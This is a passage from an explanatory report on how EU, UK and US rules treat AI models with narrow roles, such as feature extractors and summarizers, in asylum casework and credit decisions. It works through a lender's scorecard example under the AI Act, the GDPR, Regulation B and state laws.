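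Reading the source first should make omissions easier to catch, because the caseworker can compare the summary with what they have already read. But it also makes the summary much less valuable, since the summary's main purpose is to prepare people for a long transcript. The summary could still remind the caseworker of the case when they return weeks later to write the decision. The Home Office pilot compared people with and without summaries, but did not test whether reading order matters.

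The Home Office's experience provides figures for only one of the four, random checks. These checks found that a substantial share of summaries were unfit for use, a problem the inbox had not revealed. They would be more useful if a serious omission counted as a failure. Larger samples would also let the Home Office compare claimants by nationality or interview language. The pilot was too small to do this properly, and found only that outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly.

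The claimant is often the best person to notice that something is missing from the summary. Illingworth notes that claimants can already correct the record of their interview, so the Home Office could send the summary with it. It doesn't currently show claimants the summary or tell them that AI produced one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Claimants who don't know that a summary exists can't ask to correct it. Some also won't realise which omissions matter, so this safeguard works best for people with a lawyer.

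An appeal is a poor substitute for correcting the summary, because it comes late and may not succeed. It may also involve another summary. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that produces case outlines and summaries.

The Home Office could test these safeguards fairly cheaply on closed cases. It could remove one decisive fact from some of the summaries and give the files to caseworkers who haven't seen them before. One group would get the summary and the transcript, a second would get links as well, and a third would have to read the transcript first. If the missing fact raised the share of wrong decisions from 10% to 20%, about 200 decisions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No claimant would be at risk, because the real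 decisions have already been made.

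## How does the law treat a model with a narrow role?

A language model that only fills in fields is sometimes exempt from the EU's strictest AI rules, but a system that uses those fields to judge a person usually isn't. Most of the relevant laws treat a final decision made by a machine differently from one made by a person. A fixed formula counts as a machine, so a lender that lets a scorecard decide instead of a language model must still justify an automated decision.

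Suppose a lender's language model reads applicants' letters and bank documents and fills in three fields. In this example, a scorecard gives 30 points for an income above a set minimum, 40 for no missed payment in the past year, and 20 for at least two years in the current job. Software approves applications that score at least 60 points and refuses the rest. One applicant has the income but started a new job in spring. The model records a missed payment because a letter mentions a late fee that the landlord later cancelled. The applicant scores 30, so the software refuses the loan.

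### The EU exemption for narrow tasks

The AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, and judging whether a person is creditworthy is one of them. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records and design for human oversight, among other duties. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*. The system must be intended to do at least one of four things:

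- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment

*Recital 53* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples of narrow procedural tasks. Its first example is a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which fairly describes a feature extractor.

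A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Software that files visa documents into folders such as "travel itinerary" can be exempt, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because those labels are value judgments. By the same reasoning, a field for monthly income has a much better claim to exemption than a field for "reliable payer".

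The European Commission published this draft on 19 May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of the year as the target for a final version. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Why the whole credit system is still high-risk

Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the rules by dividing a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. Authorities assess such "split architectures" as a whole, and a part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the combined output materially influences a decision about someone. A procedural component can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or supply information that materially influences an individual case. The lender's extractor is designed to supply such information.

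The profiling exception leads to the same result. The scorecard evaluates the applicant's finances and reliability, so the combined system profiles people even if every field is a plain fact. The draft's section on credit includes examples of systems inside and outside the high-risk category, but none of a credit system that qualifies for the exemption.

A lender with a hand-written scorecard could also argue that the only AI in its system performs a procedural task. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and another recital excludes rules that people alone have defined, so the scorecard is probably not AI. The draft doesn't quite rule out this argument, because its rule on split architectures mentions "several AI systems" and the lender's would have only one. But the lender would have to explain why a recorded missed payment, which takes 40 points off an applicant's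 score, doesn't materially influence the decision. The argument looks weak, though no court has ruled on it.

The company that supplies the extractor may be in a better legal position if it sells a general tool for converting documents into tables. According to the European Commission, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't protect the company if its marketing promotes those uses. If the tool really is general and the lender adapts it for credit decisions, the lender can take on the provider's legal duties.

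The same document reader can fall inside or outside the credit category, depending on its intended purpose. If its main purpose is to detect forged income statements, the draft puts it outside, even if the lender also uses its output to assess creditworthiness.

### Summaries get easier treatment than formulas

The draft exempts systems more readily when a person makes the decision. For example, it exempts a chatbot that answers a caseworker's factual questions about someone applying for healthcare benefits, such as the applicant's age. It also exempts a system that summarizes medical reports the caseworker will use to grant or refuse benefits. Both exemptions depend on the caseworker reviewing the information before deciding.

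If the housing office used its model to tell a caseworker that the youngest person in the home is four, that use would probably be exempt for the same reason. If the office put the same answer into its urgency formula, the whole system would be high-risk because it would be ranking people for social housing.

This result is odd because errors are easier to measure in a filled-in schema than in a summary. The exemption makes sense only if caseworkers actually read the reports, and the Home Office's experience shows that this is hard to establish.

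The European Commission states that a provider can't exempt a system from the classification just by requiring human involvement. The provider can use the person's role only as evidence that the model's task is narrow or preparatory.

### New dates and a shorter register

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

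A private lender that launches its system before December 2027 will have to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. Lenders that use high-risk credit scoring will also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

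A provider that claims an exemption has to write down the system's purpose, why it falls within a listed use, which condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. National authorities can request this document. The provider must also enter the system in a public EU database.

The July amendment kept the database but shortened the entries. The current list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* includes the system's name and purpose and the condition the provider relies on, but no longer the short summary of the provider's grounds. A tenants' group can therefore learn from the database that a company claims to perform a "narrow procedural task", but not the company's reasons for that claim.

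### Do the exemptions invite relabelling?

In 2023, while lawmakers were negotiating the Act, more than 100 civil society groups asked them to remove the exemption. The groups objected that developers would decide whether the strict rules applied to them. The final Act still lets developers decide this, and the law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as a mechanism for providers to "self-declare" that their system is not high-risk.

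Providers are also likely to make honest mistakes. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN predicts that most providers will get this article of the law wrong. A-LIGN has an interest in saying this because it sells help with such problems, but the tension between the recital and the rule on split architectures suggests he has a point.

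The case for the exemption is that the listed areas are so broad that, without it, a tool that detects duplicate applications could face the same duties as one that rejects applicants. Authorities can also reclassify a system, order corrections and fine a provider that mislabelled it to avoid the rules.

For credit scoring, relabelling should be difficult because of the profiling exception. The greater risk is with tools that prepare files for a person. Their exemption depends on how the customer's staff use them, but the provider assesses it before the product goes on sale. If staff stop reading the reports, the database entry stays the same. Authorities could ask for usage logs that show how often staff open the original documents. They could also use decision-source attribution on past cases to measure the model's influence.

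### When producing a score is the decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to these systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

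In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a separate lender refused the loan. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it made no decisions itself. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

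The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If the lender alone counted as making a decision, applicants would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The lender in the example runs its own scorecard and refuses loans without human involvement, so Article 22 applies whatever role the language model plays. If another company ran the model and the scorecard, and the lender nearly always followed the score, then under the SCHUFA ruling that company would be making the decision.

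The law is less clear if the other company supplies only the three fields. SCHUFA's score predicted whether someone would repay, while "missed payment: yes" describes the past. But an applicant with a recorded missed payment can score at most 50, so that one field guarantees a refusal. The Court's reasoning about the gap in protection could extend to such a field, especially if only the supplier knows how the model filled it in. A field called "creditworthy" would be much closer to the SCHUFA case.

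### Explaining the result

A second ruling arose after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled (case C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

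A company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

The scorecard makes this kind of explanation easy. The lender can tell the applicant, "You scored 30 and needed 60. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 70." The applicant can then ask which payment the lender means and send proof that the landlord cancelled the fee. The lender should include the passage the model relied on to make this possible, since the model's reading is also part of the procedure.

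With direct prediction, the lender could rerun the model without the late fee, which might satisfy the Court too if the answer was stable.

The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a separate package from the AI Act amendment. Both rulings interpret the original text.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders must generally notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the passing score or didn't meet internal standards.

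When a lender uses a scoring system, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to come from the factors it actually scored. One accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. In the example, suppose half of those people scored 60 and half scored 70:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above the minimum | 30 | 15 | None |
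| No missed payment | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Two years in current job | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The lender would give the missed payment as the first reason and the short time in the job as the second. This is less informative than the explanation under the Austrian ruling, because the applicant can't tell that two years in the job would still have left them at 50 points.

Regulation B has no exemption for models with a narrow role, and it doesn't require a readable formula. A lender that uses direct prediction has the same duty to explain its decisions, but to do so it needs to know what drove the model's prediction, and the model's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of that.

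### Two state rules on influence and replacement

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, covered systems that make important decisions about people, including lending and housing decisions, or are a "substantial factor" in them. An AI output could be a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could alter the outcome. A missed payment recorded by a model meets both parts of that test, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

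But Colorado's law also exempted narrow procedural tasks, so a supplier could argue that the extractor is exempt, much as it could in the EU. In 2025 the state's lawmakers postponed the law to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so lenders need to check the current version before relying on these definitions.

California's privacy agency chose a narrower test. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but the agency dropped that wording.

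To stay outside the California rules, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The lender's automatic refusals would fail this test. Many lenders will fall outside the rules anyway, because California's privacy law exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

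### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling.

The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. A lender using ordinary personal data no longer needs a contract, consent or specific legal authority to automate a significant decision. It must still inform the applicant, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, so a hospital that automates triage has less freedom than a lender.

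UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal system. A UK credit agency therefore can't be sure whether its score alone counts as a decision.

### One design under six sets of rules

The table applies each set of rules to the lender's design, assuming that software refuses the loan without human involvement.

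| Rules | Extractor alone | Whole credit system |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | May be exempt if it is separable and only records facts | High-risk from December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Unclear if one field settles the outcome | Automated decision, with a right to contest it |
| US Regulation B | No separate duty | Specific reasons for each refusal |
| Colorado, 2024 version | Arguable | Covered |
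| California | Probably not covered | Covered, unless the data are exempt |
| UK | Probably not a decision | Automated decision, with safeguards |

The lender might try to change the last column by having staff check every extracted field against the documents. This is worth doing, since it would have caught the cancelled late fee. But it probably wouldn't make the decision a human one in California or the UK, because staff would only be checking facts and the scorecard would still determine the outcome. It wouldn't change the classification under the AI Act either.

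Staff involvement counts only if staff can consider the whole case and overrule the scorecard. Their decisions will be less consistent than the formula's and, judging by Dawes's results, probably less accurate. The lender could limit this loss by having staff decide only disputed refusals and cases where the system abstains. The remaining decisions would still be automated, and the lender would owe those applicants the explanations and safeguards that the law requires.
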